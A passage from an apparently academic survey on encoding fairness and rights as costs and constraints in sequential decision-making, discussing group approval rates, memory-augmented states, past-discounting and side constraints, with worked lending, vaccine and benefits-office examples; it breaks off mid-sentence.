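An office that handles many people at once can also compare approval rates between groups at each step and add up the gaps. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can go wrong, using the example of a bank that receives applications from a blue group and a red group in two rounds.

| | Blue approved | Red approved | Gap in rates |
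|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 0 of 1 | 0 of 100 | 0 |
| Second round | 100 of 100 | 1 of 1 | 0 |
| Both rounds | 100 of 101 | 1 of 101 | 99/101 |

Over both rounds, the bank approves 99 percent of blue applicants and 1 percent of red ones. Adding up the gaps between the groups' approval rates in each round doesn't reveal this difference, and neither does adding up their squares, because the gap is 0 in both rounds.

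The stepwise measure also gives members of the same group different weights. Suppose the bank approves one of the hundred red applicants in the first round and refuses the only one in the second. It still approves one red applicant in total, but the gaps are now −0.01 and 1, which add up to 0.99. A bank that wants to look fair therefore has a reason to approve the red applicant in the second round instead. Xu and colleagues call this temporal discrimination.

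A stepwise gap fits the form of a per-step cost because it depends only on who is applying and what the bank decides. It can also be the better measure, for example if the bank had no money to lend in the first round. The bank then treated everyone in each round alike, and the overall gap came from when people happened to apply. But if the bank could choose when to lend and knew when red applicants would come, the overall rates are better evidence of how it treated them.

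### A rate built from two totals

Xu and colleagues propose to add first and divide afterwards. At each step, every group g has a supply S_g and a demand D_g. For demographic parity, these are the number of approvals and the number of applicants. For equal opportunity, they are the number of qualified applicants approved and the number of qualified applicants. The group's long-term benefit rate is

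$$q_g(\pi)=\frac{J_{S_g}(\pi)}{J_{D_g}(\pi)},$$

and the bias is the difference between the highest and lowest rates of any groups.

Supply and demand are both expected totals, but their ratio is not. Ordinary algorithms rely on the total cost from now on being the cost of this step plus the total cost from the next step on. Rates do not add up in this way. Approving a new applicant raises a group's approval rate from 50 to 67 percent if the group had one approval out of two applicants, but only to 50.5 percent if it had fifty out of a hundred.

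The algorithm, ELBERT-PO, gets around this with the quotient rule from calculus. Learning algorithms often improve a policy by following a *gradient*, the direction in which small changes to the policy raise a quantity fastest. The gradient of a rate is

$$\nabla q_g=\frac{\nabla J_{S_g}-q_g\,\nabla J_{D_g}}{J_{D_g}}.$$

Both gradients on the right are gradients of ordinary expected totals, so standard methods can estimate them. In effect, the algorithm gives each step a score of (S_g − q_g D_g)/J_{D_g}, where q_g and J_{D_g} are the rate and expected total demand under the current policy. If a group has 50 expected applicants and a rate of 0.4, each approval scores 0.6/50 = 0.012 and each refusal scores −0.4/50 = −0.008. The algorithm must recalculate these scores whenever the policy changes, so no fixed table of costs could replace them.

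For two groups, the algorithm then maximises

$$J_r(\pi)-\alpha\,\big(q_1(\pi)-q_2(\pi)\big)^2,$$

where α sets how heavily bias counts. This penalises bias but does not guarantee that it stays under any particular limit. With more than two groups, the highest and lowest rates can switch abruptly from one group to another, so the algorithm uses a smooth approximation that never understates the bias.

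Xu and colleagues compared ELBERT-PO with three other methods in three simulations. In the lending simulation, ELBERT-PO reduced the bias in equal opportunity to 0.02, which was 87.5 percent lower than the bias of an agent trained only for profit and more than 75 percent lower than that of two other fairness methods. In the vaccination simulation, it reached a bias of 0.01 and kept as many people healthy as an agent trained only to keep people healthy. One of the other methods matched its bias but earned much less reward. In the third simulation, agents divided 30 units of attention among five sites to discover incidents, and ELBERT-PO had both the lowest bias and the fewest missed incidents.

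These are harder versions of two environments from earlier research. In the original attention task, an agent with no fairness goal already had a bias of only about 0.05, which left little room to show any advantage.

A policy can also equalise rates by changing demand. Suppose an office pays 50 of 100 claimants from one group. If a longer form discourages 40 of the 50 unpaid claimants from applying, the group's rate rises from 50 to 83 percent, although the office pays nobody new. In the lending simulation, bias fell partly because the disadvantaged group had fewer qualified applicants, though Xu and colleagues describe the drop as mild. In the attention task, bias fell largely because incidents became more common at the best-served site and rarer at the worst-served one. Xu and colleagues suggest preventing such effects by adding a reward for demand, which is an ordinary expected total.

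### Rates with a fixed target

Rates are easy to turn into costs if the designer compares each with a fixed number instead of with another rate. Suppose group g's approval rate must be at least τ. Multiplying both sides by the group's total demand, which is positive, gives

$$\frac{J_{S_g}(\pi)}{J_{D_g}(\pi)}\ge\tau\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(\tau D_g(s_t,a_t)-S_g(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]\le 0.$$

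The right-hand side is a per-step cost with a budget of zero. With a target approval rate of 70 percent, each refusal has a cost of 0.7 and each approval has a cost of −0.3, so 70 approvals offset 30 refusals. This works even if the policy affects how many people apply. A second budget can set a maximum rate in the same way. If both groups' rates must lie between 65 and 75 percent, four budgets are enough, and the rates can differ by at most ten percentage points.

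Requiring two rates to equal each other, whatever their level, instead gives

$$J_{S_1}(\pi)\,J_{D_2}(\pi)=J_{S_2}(\pi)\,J_{D_1}(\pi).$$

Each side of the equal-rates condition is a product of two quantities that depend on the policy, so the condition is no longer linear in the occupancy measure. It becomes linear again if both demands are constants, which is why Wen and colleagues' version of parity fits a CMDP.

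An example shows that this obstacle is real. Suppose a strict policy approves 20 percent of each group's applicants and a generous one approves 80 percent. Group A has 100 applicants under either policy. Group B has 100 under the generous policy but only 50 under the strict one, because refusals discourage its members from reapplying. The office tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between the policies.

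| Policy | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 of 100 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Generous | 80 of 100 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Coin toss, expected totals | 50 of 100 (50%) | 45 of 75 (60%) |

Each policy has equal rates between groups, but their mixture has a gap of ten percentage points. By the mixture test, no set of costs and budgets can permit both policies and forbid their mixture.

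Calling this coin toss unfair is odd, since the office ends up approving both groups at the same rate whichever way the coin lands. The measure shows a gap only because it divides one expected total by another. But as with the two like applicants, no cost can distinguish the single coin toss from separate random choices in every state, and those separate choices may treat the groups unequally in many runs.

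### Who would set the target

A designer without a target could solve the CMDP for many values of τ and keep the solution with the highest reward. But then the reward would determine the target. A bank would get the most profitable approval rate, and a benefits office the rate that saves the most staff time.

Because it is difficult to choose a trade-off between performance and fairness in advance, *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) presents a method that computes several policies, each balancing the two differently, and lets stakeholders choose among them. In tests on hiring and fraud detection, policies that were fair between groups were not necessarily fair between individuals, or vice versa. Seeing the options makes the stakeholders' choice better informed, but somebody still has to decide who counts as a stakeholder, and a bank's customers may be left out.

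The law entitles every eligible person to payment, which suggests a target of 100 percent for equal opportunity in a benefits office. The cost is then 1 for each eligible person refused, with no need to compare groups. If some mistakes are unavoidable, setting a lower target means deciding how many eligible people may go unpaid. A legislature has a better claim to make that decision than an engineer, or an office that saves money when the target is low. Demographic parity has no similar entitlement behind it, since nobody has a right to belong to a group with a particular approval rate.

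Even with an agreed target, the office may be unable to measure equal opportunity. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, point out that if a lender measures equal opportunity only among accepted applicants, the gap between groups is always zero, because everyone in that sample was accepted. They use a second model to predict which rejected applicants would have repaid. But an agent can then exploit that model's errors to reduce the measured gap without reducing the true gap. Their algorithm therefore limits an estimate of the bias these errors cause. In partly simulated environments, it did about as well as an agent that knew the true outcomes.

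### Fairness as merit

*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2016) defines fairness by long-term reward, without comparing rates between groups. An agent may never choose one action with a higher probability than another unless the first brings more long-term reward. This rule is called *meritocratic fairness*. Under it, a company may not favour one pool of applicants over another unless hiring from the first is better for the company in the long run.

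In a known environment, this requirement fits a CMDP surprisingly well. The long-term value of each action, assuming the best decisions afterwards, is a fixed number that does not depend on the agent's policy. If action a is at least as good as action b in state s, a Markovian policy must satisfy

$$x_\pi(s,b)-x_\pi(s,a)\le 0.$$

That is a cost of 1 for b and −1 for a in that state, with a budget of zero. There is always an optimal policy that is fair in this sense, so once the company knows which actions are best, it can be fair without giving up any reward.

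The difficulty arises during learning, because Jabbari and colleagues want the agent to be fair to the people it meets in training too. It may not favour an action until it is confident that the action is better. They describe a row of states in which one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5, except that the last may give 1. Until the agent has reached the last state, both actions might be equally good, so it has to choose between them with equal probability. With twenty states, it takes about a million steps on average to make the nineteen forward moves in a row that it needs. An agent without the constraint could reach the last state in nineteen steps by always moving forward.

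In general, the learning time grows exponentially with the number of states, even if the agent may choose a worse action slightly more often than a better one. If the agent is instead forbidden only from favouring a substantially worse action, the learning time grows polynomially with the number of states, but still exponentially as the agent gives more weight to the distant future.

Jabbari and colleagues acknowledge that their definition permits a kind of discrimination. A company may always hire from group A when A's candidates are better, but toss a coin to choose between the groups when B's are better. The definition also measures merit by value to the decision-maker. An eligible claimant whose case takes a lot of staff time has less merit in this sense, but no less right to be paid. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports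 that Grazzi and colleagues later proposed ranking candidates against others in their own group. This addresses differences between groups, but still measures merit by value to the decision-maker.

### Parity that does damage later

Much of this research responds to *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, in which Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied what happens to a disadvantaged group after a bank equalises its lending. In their model, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. They found that both demographic parity and equal opportunity can raise the group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. A bank that only maximises profit never lowers the average score, as long as all loans with an expected profit also raise the borrower's expected score.

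For example, suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 1 and raises the borrower's score by 1, while a default costs the bank 4 and lowers the score by 2. The larger group has 1,000 members, and 60 percent of them have a 90 percent chance of repaying. The smaller group has 100 members, and 20 percent of them have that chance. Everyone else in both groups has a 50 percent chance.

A bank that maximises profit lends only to the people with a 90 percent chance of repaying. The smaller group gets 20 loans, and its scores rise by 14 in total. Under demographic parity, the bank's cheapest option is to raise the smaller group's lending rate to 60 percent by making 40 more loans to people who are as likely to default as to repay. These loans lower the group's scores by 20, so it ends up 6 points below where it started. Equal opportunity requires about 49 extra loans rather than 40, which leaves the group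 about 10 points below where it started.

Liu and colleagues found that either standard can do harm in cases where the other does good, so neither is safer in general. They note that harm is less likely if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay, because it then lends that group too little to begin with. In their main model, they consider a single round of lending and assume that a refusal does not affect a person's score. The mechanism only partly applies to a benefits office. Eligible people do not risk default by being paid, but someone paid in error can end up in debt if the office later asks for the money back.

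Their proposed alternative is to maximise the disadvantaged group's average improvement while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. This has the form of a CMDP and no longer refers to the other group, but it requires a good prediction of how loans affect people. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method for single decisions that keeps the probability of returning a model with unfair later effects below a level the user chooses.

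Other work compares groups by outcomes instead of approvals. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) requires the average gain in qualifications to be the same in each group. A person's total gain is the sum of their gains at each step, so if the groups are fixed, the gap between them is again a difference between two sums, which budgets can limit.

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, require the groups' average scores to end up within α of each other. They define the price of fairness as the share of the best possible utility that the decision-maker loses to this requirement in the worst case. In a single round, this price approaches 100 percent as α shrinks to zero, even for groups whose scores are distributed almost identically. Over many rounds, however, a decision-maker can first select people whose scores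 are likely to improve, even at a loss, and make up the loss later. Jabbari and Wang prove that simple policies of this kind can remove the disparity with a low price of fairness. They conclude that the conflict between fairness and utility results largely from looking only one step ahead.

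## Fairness over time and the use of memory

An agent that plans many steps ahead can still treat people unfairly along the way. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, give the example of a programme with 80,000 doses of vaccine for two countries, A and B. Under the more economical plan, A gets 20,000 doses a month for two months, and then B gets the same. Under the other plan, each country gets 10,000 doses a month for four months. Both plans deliver 40,000 doses to each country, but the second may seem fairer because people vaccinated early are less likely to fall ill while others wait. COVAX, the international programme for distributing COVID-19 vaccines, aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took past deliveries into account.

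### When to measure

Alamdari and colleagues start from a measure of how well each party has done so far, such as the doses a country has received. *Long-term fairness* applies a fairness score to these totals only at the end. *Periodic fairness* applies it at regular intervals, and *anytime fairness* applies it after every step. A designer can also apply the score whenever a condition is met, such as the delivery of another million doses. These terms are not standard, and Valdrighi and colleagues, for example, use "long-term fairness" for constraints that must hold at every step.

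Suppose the designer measures unfairness as the gap between the two countries' totals and adds up the gaps found at each check. The table gives the results in thousands of doses and includes a third plan that sends 20,000 doses to each country in alternate months.

| Plan | Gap after each month | Final gap only | Check every two months | Check every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 20, 40, 20, 0 | 0 | 40 | 80 |
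| A, B, A, B | 20, 0, 20, 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Both in parallel | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The final gap is zero under every plan. A check every two months misses the gaps that open and close between checks.

Even monthly checks don't record which country was ahead. If the programme delivers in the order A, B, B, A, the gaps are again 20, 0, 20 and 0, but this time each country is ahead once. Alamdari and colleagues suggest that unfairness against someone at one time might balance unfairness in their favour at another. They therefore add up how far each party is above or below the average at every step. For country A, this gives 10 + 0 + 10 + 0 = 20 under A, B, A, B, and 10 + 0 − 10 + 0 = 0 under A, B, B, A.

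Part of the complaint about timing can be addressed without any memory of past deliveries. Each country can have its own cost, which adds up how many months after the first delivery each of its doses arrives. If A gets all its doses first, A's cost is 20 thousand dose-months and B's is 100 thousand. If the countries are supplied in parallel, or in the order A, B, B, A, each country's cost is 60 thousand. A budget of 60 thousand for each country therefore excludes the plan that puts A first, and the costs depend only on the date and the shipment. But these budgets limit expected waiting, so they also permit a coin toss that decides which country gets all its doses first. To rule that out, the agent has to know how far ahead either country already is.

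### Adding a tally to the state

State augmentation adds a record of past events to the state, so that a cost that depends on those events becomes Markovian. The designer chooses the record's initial contents and a rule for updating it after each step. The enlarged process is still Markovian because the next record depends only on the current record and what happens in the current step.

In the vaccine example, the record is a pair of totals (a, b), which starts at (0, 0). Sending 20,000 doses to A changes it to (a + 20, b). To express anytime fairness, the designer sets the cost of each delivery at the gap that it leaves:

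$$c\big((a,b),\text{delivery}\big)=|a'-b'|,$$

where a′ and b′ are the new totals. If the record is (20, 0), sending the next 20,000 doses to A costs 40, and sending them to B costs nothing. If the record is (0, 20), these costs are reversed. Without the record, the same delivery would have the same cost in both situations.

The same record can express long-term fairness. The designer can charge the final gap in the last month, or charge each month for the change in the gap since the month before. If A goes first, the monthly changes are 20, 20, −20 and −20, which add up to the final gap of zero. This works for any score W of the totals G, because the intermediate terms cancel:

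$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[W(G_{t+1})-W(G_t)\big]=W(G_T)-W(G_0).$$

Siddique and colleagues use this method for Gini welfare. In their example, an agent can give one more unit to either of two people. It should choose the second person if the totals so far are 10 and 2, and the first if they are 2 and 10, even though the situation is otherwise the same. If the designer discounts later results, the record must also include the current discount weight, γ^t.

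### Remembering one decision

Memory also solves the problem of the two like applicants, whom the office must either both approve or both reject. No set of budgets could permit both fair pairs of decisions and exclude a separate coin toss for each applicant, because the office kept no record of its first decision. If the state at the second decision includes the first one, the cost can be set to 1 when the two decisions differ and 0 when they match. The expected cost is then the probability that the applicants get different answers, and a budget of zero requires that probability to be zero.

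Approving both, rejecting both and tossing one coin for both all cost 0. Tossing a separate coin for each costs one half, which exceeds the budget. The mixture test no longer rules out such a cost, because the two ways of tossing coins now have different occupancy measures. With separate coins, each of the four combinations of first and second decision has probability one quarter. With a single coin, the two matching combinations have probability one half each.

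The encoding is therefore faithful. It also corrects the case in which the office earned a point per approval and could approve only one applicant on average. The office's best permitted policy is now to toss one coin and approve both applicants or neither, where before it was the unfair policy. With ten like applicants, the office still has to remember only the first decision, since it can compare each later decision with that one.

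A real caseload has many kinds of claim, and the office would need a record for each kind. If each record can be "none yet", "approved" or "rejected", twenty kinds of claim give 3²⁰ possible memories, or about 3.5 billion. Someone must also decide which claims are alike.

The budget also creates a moral problem if the office wrongly rejected the first applicant. It then requires the office to reject the second as well, since approving her would cost 1. A better design would let the office reopen the first claim and remove the cost once both applicants have the right answer.

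### How much memory is needed

Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough to make a measure of people's status Markovian exactly when the measure is *value-regular*. A value-regular measure takes only finitely many values, and for each value, a finite automaton can recognise the histories that lead to it. A finite automaton is a machine that reads the history one step at a time and has a fixed number of internal states.

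The proof is short in both directions. If such automata exist, the designer can run them in parallel and use their internal states as the memory. Conversely, if a finite memory works, the memory and the original state together form an automaton that recognises the right histories.

A more lenient fairness rule can require more memory. Suppose an office gives grants to Ann and Ben one at a time, and neither may ever be more than one grant ahead. The office needs only four memory states: Ann is ahead by one, Ben is ahead by one, they are level, or the rule has already been broken. If the rule allows a lead of up to a hundred grants, the office needs 202 states. If the rule allows any lead and the office only has to know whether the two are level now, no finite number of states is enough for an endless process, because the lead can grow without limit.

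Running totals are generally not value-regular either, for the same reason. But if a process has a fixed last step and finitely many states and actions, it has only finitely many histories, so some finite memory is always large enough. Alamdari and colleagues note that designers can often store totals in practice because policies may not run long enough to reach the limit.

### Doughnuts and loans

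Alamdari and colleagues tested several kinds of memory in two simulations. In the first, a shop bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps. Each of five customers is at the counter with probability 0.8, and the server chooses one of the five to receive the doughnut. If that customer is away, the doughnut is wasted and the server gets no reward for that step. Otherwise, the reward is the sum of log(doughnuts so far + 1) over all customers, which is a form of Nash welfare.

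One agent stored every customer's total. Another stored only how far each total was above the lowest, and a third stored the totals but reset them to zero whenever they were all equal. A fourth had no separate record and used a recurrent neural network, which has to learn what to remember. The researchers compared these agents with a fixed turn-taking rule and a server that chose at random.

Their own method, FairQCM, stores every total and learns more from each step. Suppose the server gives Ann a doughnut when she has had three and Ben two. The designer's update rule also determines what the new totals and the reward would have been if Ann had had four and Ben three. FairQCM adds up to 32 such imagined cases to its training data for each real step. This works because the totals affect only the reward, not who comes to the counter.

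The second simulation models a bank that can grant one loan at each of 40 steps. Its four possible borrowers belong to two groups, whose members start with repayment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 respectively. A repaid loan raises the borrower's probability by 0.1, and a default lowers it by 0.1. The fairness score at each step is the negative of the difference between the numbers of loans the two groups have received. The bank also receives a large penalty at the end if its profit is below 10 percent.

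FairQCM had the best fairness scores of the learning agents in both simulations, and every agent in the lending task reached the profit target. The recurrent network did better than some of the agents with a designed memory, and it learned faster not to waste doughnuts. In the shop, FairQCM used the same record as one of the agents it beat, so the improvement came from its training method. An agent can therefore fail to learn a fair policy even when its state contains the information needed for one.

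The best record also depends on the score. The lending score is a difference between two totals, so a record of that difference is enough. In the shop, the value of another doughnut depends on how many a customer has already had, and a record of differences omits that number. The lending score ignores what loans do to borrowers, so it can reward the harmful lending that Liu and colleagues described.

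### Letting the past fade

Complete totals become harder to use over time. In *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) calculate how many combinations of totals a table would have to cover. If ten people can each receive up to one unit per step, and the table rounds totals to whole units, each person has about 100 possible totals after 100 steps, which gives 10²⁰ combinations. After 10,000 steps, there are 10⁴⁰. Storing averages keeps the totals small, but the agent must also store the number of steps, because a new result changes an average over many steps less than an average over a few.

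Their solution is to discount the past as reinforcement learning discounts the future. If u is what a person receives at the present step, the new tally is

$$Z_t=\gamma_p\,Z_{t-1}+u_t,$$

with γ_p between 0 and 1. At 0 the agent remembers nothing, and at 1 it remembers everything. For anything in between, the tally can never exceed the largest possible u divided by 1 − γ_p. With γ_p = 0.99, the limit is 100 times the largest u however long the process runs, and the weight of a past event halves every 69 steps. With γ_p = 0.9, it halves about every 6.6 steps. A fixed limit need not be a low one, though. Ten people with tallies of up to 100 still give 10²⁰ combinations.

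Kumar and Yeoh tested this in a simulation where ten people compete for two items at each step. Two of the ten always benefit greatly from an item, so an agent that ignored the past would keep favouring them. The reward weighted the change in welfare at 0.9 and the total benefit at 0.1. Agents trained with full recall were effective in runs of up to 500 steps, but in runs of 10,000 steps they were no fairer than agents with no memory. Agents with fading tallies learned fair policies at every length. The best rate of fading depended on the goal. For Nash welfare, γ_p = 0.9 was enough, but maximin needed 0.99 because its score changes only when the worst-off person's position does.

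The experiment is good evidence that a standard learning algorithm has difficulty with raw totals, but weaker evidence that fair agents must forget. Every agent trained for a million steps, which allows 10,000 complete runs if each lasts 100 steps, but only 100 if each lasts 10,000 steps. The agents with fading tallies had the same limit, so it cannot explain the whole difference, but agents with full recall may need more training. The form of the record may matter too. For maximin, an agent would only need to store how far each person is ahead of the worst-off, and these numbers stay small as long as the policy is fair. None of the agents tested used such a record.

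#### Old advantages and old wrongs

Kumar and Yeoh also give a moral reason for fading. Suppose Alice is the only claimant for ten steps, and then Bob joins. With full recall, the agent may give everything to Bob until he has caught up, though Alice took nothing from him. They add that people tend to give less weight to distant events and to forgive old wrongs more readily.

Fading gives Alice a turn sooner, but only because it shrinks all old differences, whatever caused them. Suppose a benefits office wrongly withholds forty weeks' income from a family and never pays it back. With weekly steps and γ_p = 0.99, the loss appears in the office's tally as about three weeks' income after five years, although the family is still owed all forty. The office also has less reason to pay if it can wait for the tally to fade.

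The research on forgiveness describes how people tend to judge, which does not justify discounting a debt. A family can choose to forgive, but a discount factor reduces the debt whether or not they agree. For Alice and Bob, a more accurate remedy is to start comparing their totals when Bob arrives. The designer can then use a fading tally for ordinary good and bad luck, and a separate tally for debts that falls only when the office pays.

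#### Windows

Another way to limit memory is to consider only the most recent decisions. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, the framework that lets stakeholders choose among several policies, does this by measuring fairness over a sliding window, partly to reduce computation. Some measures of individual fairness compare every pair of people in the history, and 1,000 people form 499,500 pairs.

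With a long window, recent decisions have little influence, and a policy can be fair over the whole window but unfair over part of it. An office might approve two groups equally often over 1,000 decisions but refuse everyone from one group in the last fifty. Fairness within every short window does not guarantee fairness over a longer period. If Ann gets six of every eleven grants and Ben gets five, in a fixed repeating order, every window of eleven grants is as even as possible, but after 1,100 grants Ann is a hundred ahead.

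The window must also be long enough to include everyone. In a fraud-detection example from *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, customers on different continents make purchases at different hours, so a window of a few hours might include customers from only one continent. The framework can also adjust the window's length automatically, by giving older decisions less weight and dropping them once a set number of successive decisions have barely changed the fairness score. This saves memory, but it may discard an old injustice that still matters to the person who suffered it, because one person's case may barely change an average.

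### Can enough memory make every harm additive?

A defender of summed costs can generalise from these repairs. Let the state contain the complete history h, and let F(h) be any judgement of how bad a complete history is. Charge nothing until the last step, and then charge F(h). The expected total cost is

$$J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[F(h)\big].$$

F can be any function, so it can penalise different answers for similar applicants, the largest gap there ever was between two countries, or the loss of whoever ended up worst off. On this view, summed costs can express any harm, and the apparent counterexamples only left necessary information out of the state.

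This is correct for every judgement that is an expected score for complete histories. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* showed that the four older axioms of expected utility are enough when rewards may depend on the whole history. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* proves a related result by showing that a designer can choose rewards and a discount factor that give every history a different total, then define the score as a function of that total.

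For example, suppose approving a claim counts as 1, refusing it as 2 and passing it to a caseworker as 3, with a discount factor of one tenth. If the office approves, passes on and then refuses, the total is 1 + 0.3 + 0.02 = 1.32, and its digits list the three actions in order. A single number can therefore record the whole sequence, if the computer stores enough digits.

A much simpler record is often enough. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) add a running total of past rewards, adjusted for discounting, to the state and call this total *stock*. They show that for many goals that depend on the distribution of the final total, some optimal policy needs only the current state and the stock.

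Storing the running total in the state helps with the policy that was safe on average but cost 100 in one run out of ten, against a limit of 25. The designer can assign a cost of 1 when the total first passes 25. The expected cost is then the probability of exceeding the limit, which is 0.1 for this policy, so a budget of 0.05 excludes it. The designer can instead assign a cost equal to the amount above 25, which gives an expected excess of 7.5. An ordinary CMDP with this state can include both constraints.

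#### What histories leave out

An expected score cannot express every judgement about chances. Suppose each claimant should have at least an even chance of seeing a caseworker, and a higher chance makes no moral difference. Take a case with two possible histories, one in which she sees a caseworker and one in which she does not. If the first has probability p, a policy's expected score is

$$p\,F(\text{seen})+(1-p)\,F(\text{not seen}).$$

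A chance of one half and a chance of 1 should score the same, which requires both histories to have the same score. But then a chance of zero scores the same too. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* uses a threshold of this kind to show that some goals cannot be expressed as an expected score for histories. The paper compares only policies that ignore the past, but the calculation above applies to all policies.

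More memory would not help, because the threshold is a nonlinear function of the expectation itself. The record can include everything that happened to the claimant without including how likely it was. Ex ante fairness has the same problem, since once Ann has the grant, her history may be the same whether she won a fair coin toss or the office always meant to choose her.

Budgets can fill part of this gap. Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 1 if the claimant does not see a caseworker, and the budget for expected cost is one half. This permits exactly the policies that give her at least an even chance of seeing one, although a single score cannot rank the policies correctly. In general, each budget can set a limit on the probabilities of histories.

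Budgets on summed costs still cannot express a requirement that permits two policies and forbids a mixture of them. Suppose the office has one grant and two equally strong claims, one from Ann, who applied first, and one from Ben. Claimants might accept a rule that favours the earlier application, which gives the grant to Ann, or one that favours the later, which gives it to Ben, but object to deciding by lot. Any budgets that permit both rules also permit a coin toss between them, however detailed the recorded history.

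Equal group rates computed from expected totals are another exception, for the reason given earlier. A designer can instead compare the rates in each completed run by storing the counts and adding a penalty for the gap at the end. That is a different standard, because chance alone will make the rates differ in many runs even if the office treats both groups alike.

#### A single charge at the end

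Even where the defence succeeds, the cost may have little to do with the step at which the agent incurs it. If F(h) is added after the last claim of the year, the cost of a family's lost income in January is assigned to the last decision. The designer must also have judged every complete history in advance, and adding zeros to one final number does not help with that judgement.

Spreading the cost over the steps is more informative, but the amounts can still mislead. When the vaccine programme finally sends doses to B, the change in the gap is −20, as though the delivery undid an earlier harm, even though people in B who fell ill while waiting are still ill.

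Learning is also harder, because an agent penalized only at the end has to work out which of its many decisions were responsible. If the state is the complete history, the agent never returns to a state within a run, so it cannot look up what happened the last time it was there. With three actions and forty claims, there are about 10¹⁹ possible sequences of actions, even before counting differences between the claims. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a penalty at step 1,000 also has to be about 23,000 times larger to count as much as it would without discounting.

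Per-step costs also let an overseer see in June how much of a yearly budget the office has used, while there is still time to act. A single cost charged in December appears only after the harm is done. If the process has no last step, the designer has to spread the cost over the steps anyway, and the judgement must converge as the history grows.

None of this applies to the like-applicants rule, where the office needs to remember only one decision and the cost arises as soon as it treats someone differently. A harm therefore fits a per-step cost well if a small record is enough to show, at each step, what the agent is doing wrong. A complete record also raises a moral problem of its own, since in a benefits office it would be a permanent file on everyone who had ever made a claim.

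## Rights as limits on what the agent itself may do

The costs discussed so far measure harms that an agent should keep low, whoever causes them. Many people think rights instead limit what the agent itself may do. If Ann has a right against police searching her home without a warrant, they may not do so even to prevent two illegal searches elsewhere.

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, calls a prohibition of this kind a *side constraint*. It limits what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of reducing violations. A side constraint against using people in certain ways differs from an instruction to minimise such use, because minimising it may involve using someone in one of those ways.

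Nozick himself raises the objection that if respecting a right matters so much, it seems irrational to refuse one violation that would prevent several. He answers that people lead separate lives. A person may accept pain at the dentist's to avoid worse pain later, because she is the one who gains. But society is not another person who gains when one of its members loses. Someone who sacrifices Ann for Ben and Carla uses her to benefit them, and she gets nothing that makes up for it.

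Side constraints resemble Taurek's refusal to add up different people's losses, but they apply to different choices. Taurek would toss a coin to decide whether David or the five get the drug. A side constraint against killing allows the drug's owner to give it to the five, since doing so does not kill David, but would forbid him to kill David to make more of the drug.

In a footnote, Nozick says he hopes to avoid the question of whether an agent may break a side constraint to prevent a catastrophe. He also recommends a 1968 book on optimisation, both for its methods and for the limits of what they can show about rights. Those methods include penalty functions, which penalise breaking a constraint much as the multipliers in a CMDP do.

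### One violation now or two later

Suppose the benefits office holds medical records, and each claimant has a right that nobody share their record without their consent. A thief at another agency is about to sell Ben's and Carla's records. The office can stop him by giving Ann's record to investigators, but Ann refuses to consent.

In another version, a fault in the office's own software replaces the thief. Unless an engineer uses Ann's record to repair the fault today, the only action open to the office tomorrow will send Ben's and Carla's records to strangers. The table compares a cost of 1 for each violation by anyone with a cost of 1 for each violation by the office.

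| Source of the later violations | Office's choice today | Cost of all violations | Cost of the office's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | Pass on Ann's record | 1 | 1 |
| Thief | Keep it | 2 | 0 |
| Software fault | Pass on Ann's record | 1 | 1 |
| Software fault | Keep it | 2 | 2 |

An office that minimises all violations passes on Ann's record in both versions. An office that minimises only its own violations keeps the record from the investigators but gives it to the engineer. A side constraint forbids passing on the record in either version. Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, stresses that an agent may not break such a constraint even to commit fewer violations itself.

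As with headaches and deaths, discounting can change the answer for no moral reason. With γ = 0.99, the office keeps Ann's record if the two later violations are at least 69 steps away.

The software version assumes that every action open to the office tomorrow would wrong someone. If the office could decline to send the other records, the best plan would be to keep all three private. Portmore makes the same point about a person who would in fact wrong two people tomorrow but could refrain. That person should refrain today as well, because wronging nobody is still possible. An agent that plans ahead can find this option if it correctly models its own later choices.

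### A price, an allowance and a ban

The designer can use a penalty, a positive budget or a zero budget to discourage the office from passing on records. In the version with the thief, the designer charges the office only for its own violations.

A penalty allows a large enough reward to outweigh a right. If stopping the thief brings a reward of 6 and passing on Ann's record has a penalty of 5, the office passes on the record. It would do the same to save staff time worth 6 points. As with a lexical rule, a large enough penalty prevents this under the best policy in a finite problem, provided another action is always available, but some randomised policies still rank in the wrong order.

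A positive budget allows some violations, even for trivial reasons. With a budget of 0.1 expected violations, the office may pass on Ann's record with probability 0.1, and with a budget of 1 it may do so for certain. If passing on a record saves one minute of staff time and has no other effect on the reward, the best policy uses the whole budget. A side constraint permits no violations, whereas a penalty permits any number whose gain in reward exceeds the penalty, and a budget permits a limited number even if they gain almost nothing.

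A zero budget on a named act does encode a ban. Let c(s, a) be 1 whenever a is the forbidden act in state s, and 0 otherwise. No term in the expected total can be negative, so

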